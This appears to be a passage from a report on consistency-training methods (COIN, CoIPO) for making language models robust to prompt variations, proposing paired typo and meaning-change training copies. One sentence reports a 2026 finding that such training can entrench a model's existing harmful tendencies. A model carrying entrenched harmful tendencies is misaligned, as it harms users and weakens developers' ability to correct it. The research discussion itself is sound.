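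COIN and CoIPO give some protection because they train the model to keep certain examples apart from the original. In COIN, these examples have the same instruction but a different input, and in CoIPO they come from a different task. Neither method trains the model to distinguish nearly identical instructions that require different answers, such as one that asks for the "max" and one that asks for the "min". Yang and colleagues found that CoIPO did little harm to general ability. Qwen 7B's mathematics score rose from 70.1% to 74.4%, while its programming score fell from 35.6% to 32.8%. However, those tests also contain no pairs of nearly identical instructions with different answers.

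Another risk of consistency training is that it copies behaviour from one prompt to another whether or not the behaviour is good. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that this training can strengthen harmful tendencies a model already has.

Developers could teach the selective robustness that Ismailov and Asanova call for by adding two altered copies of each training question. One copy would contain a typo and keep the original answer, and the other would contain a small edit that changes the meaning and have a new answer. A model that ignored every small edit would then get half the copies wrong.
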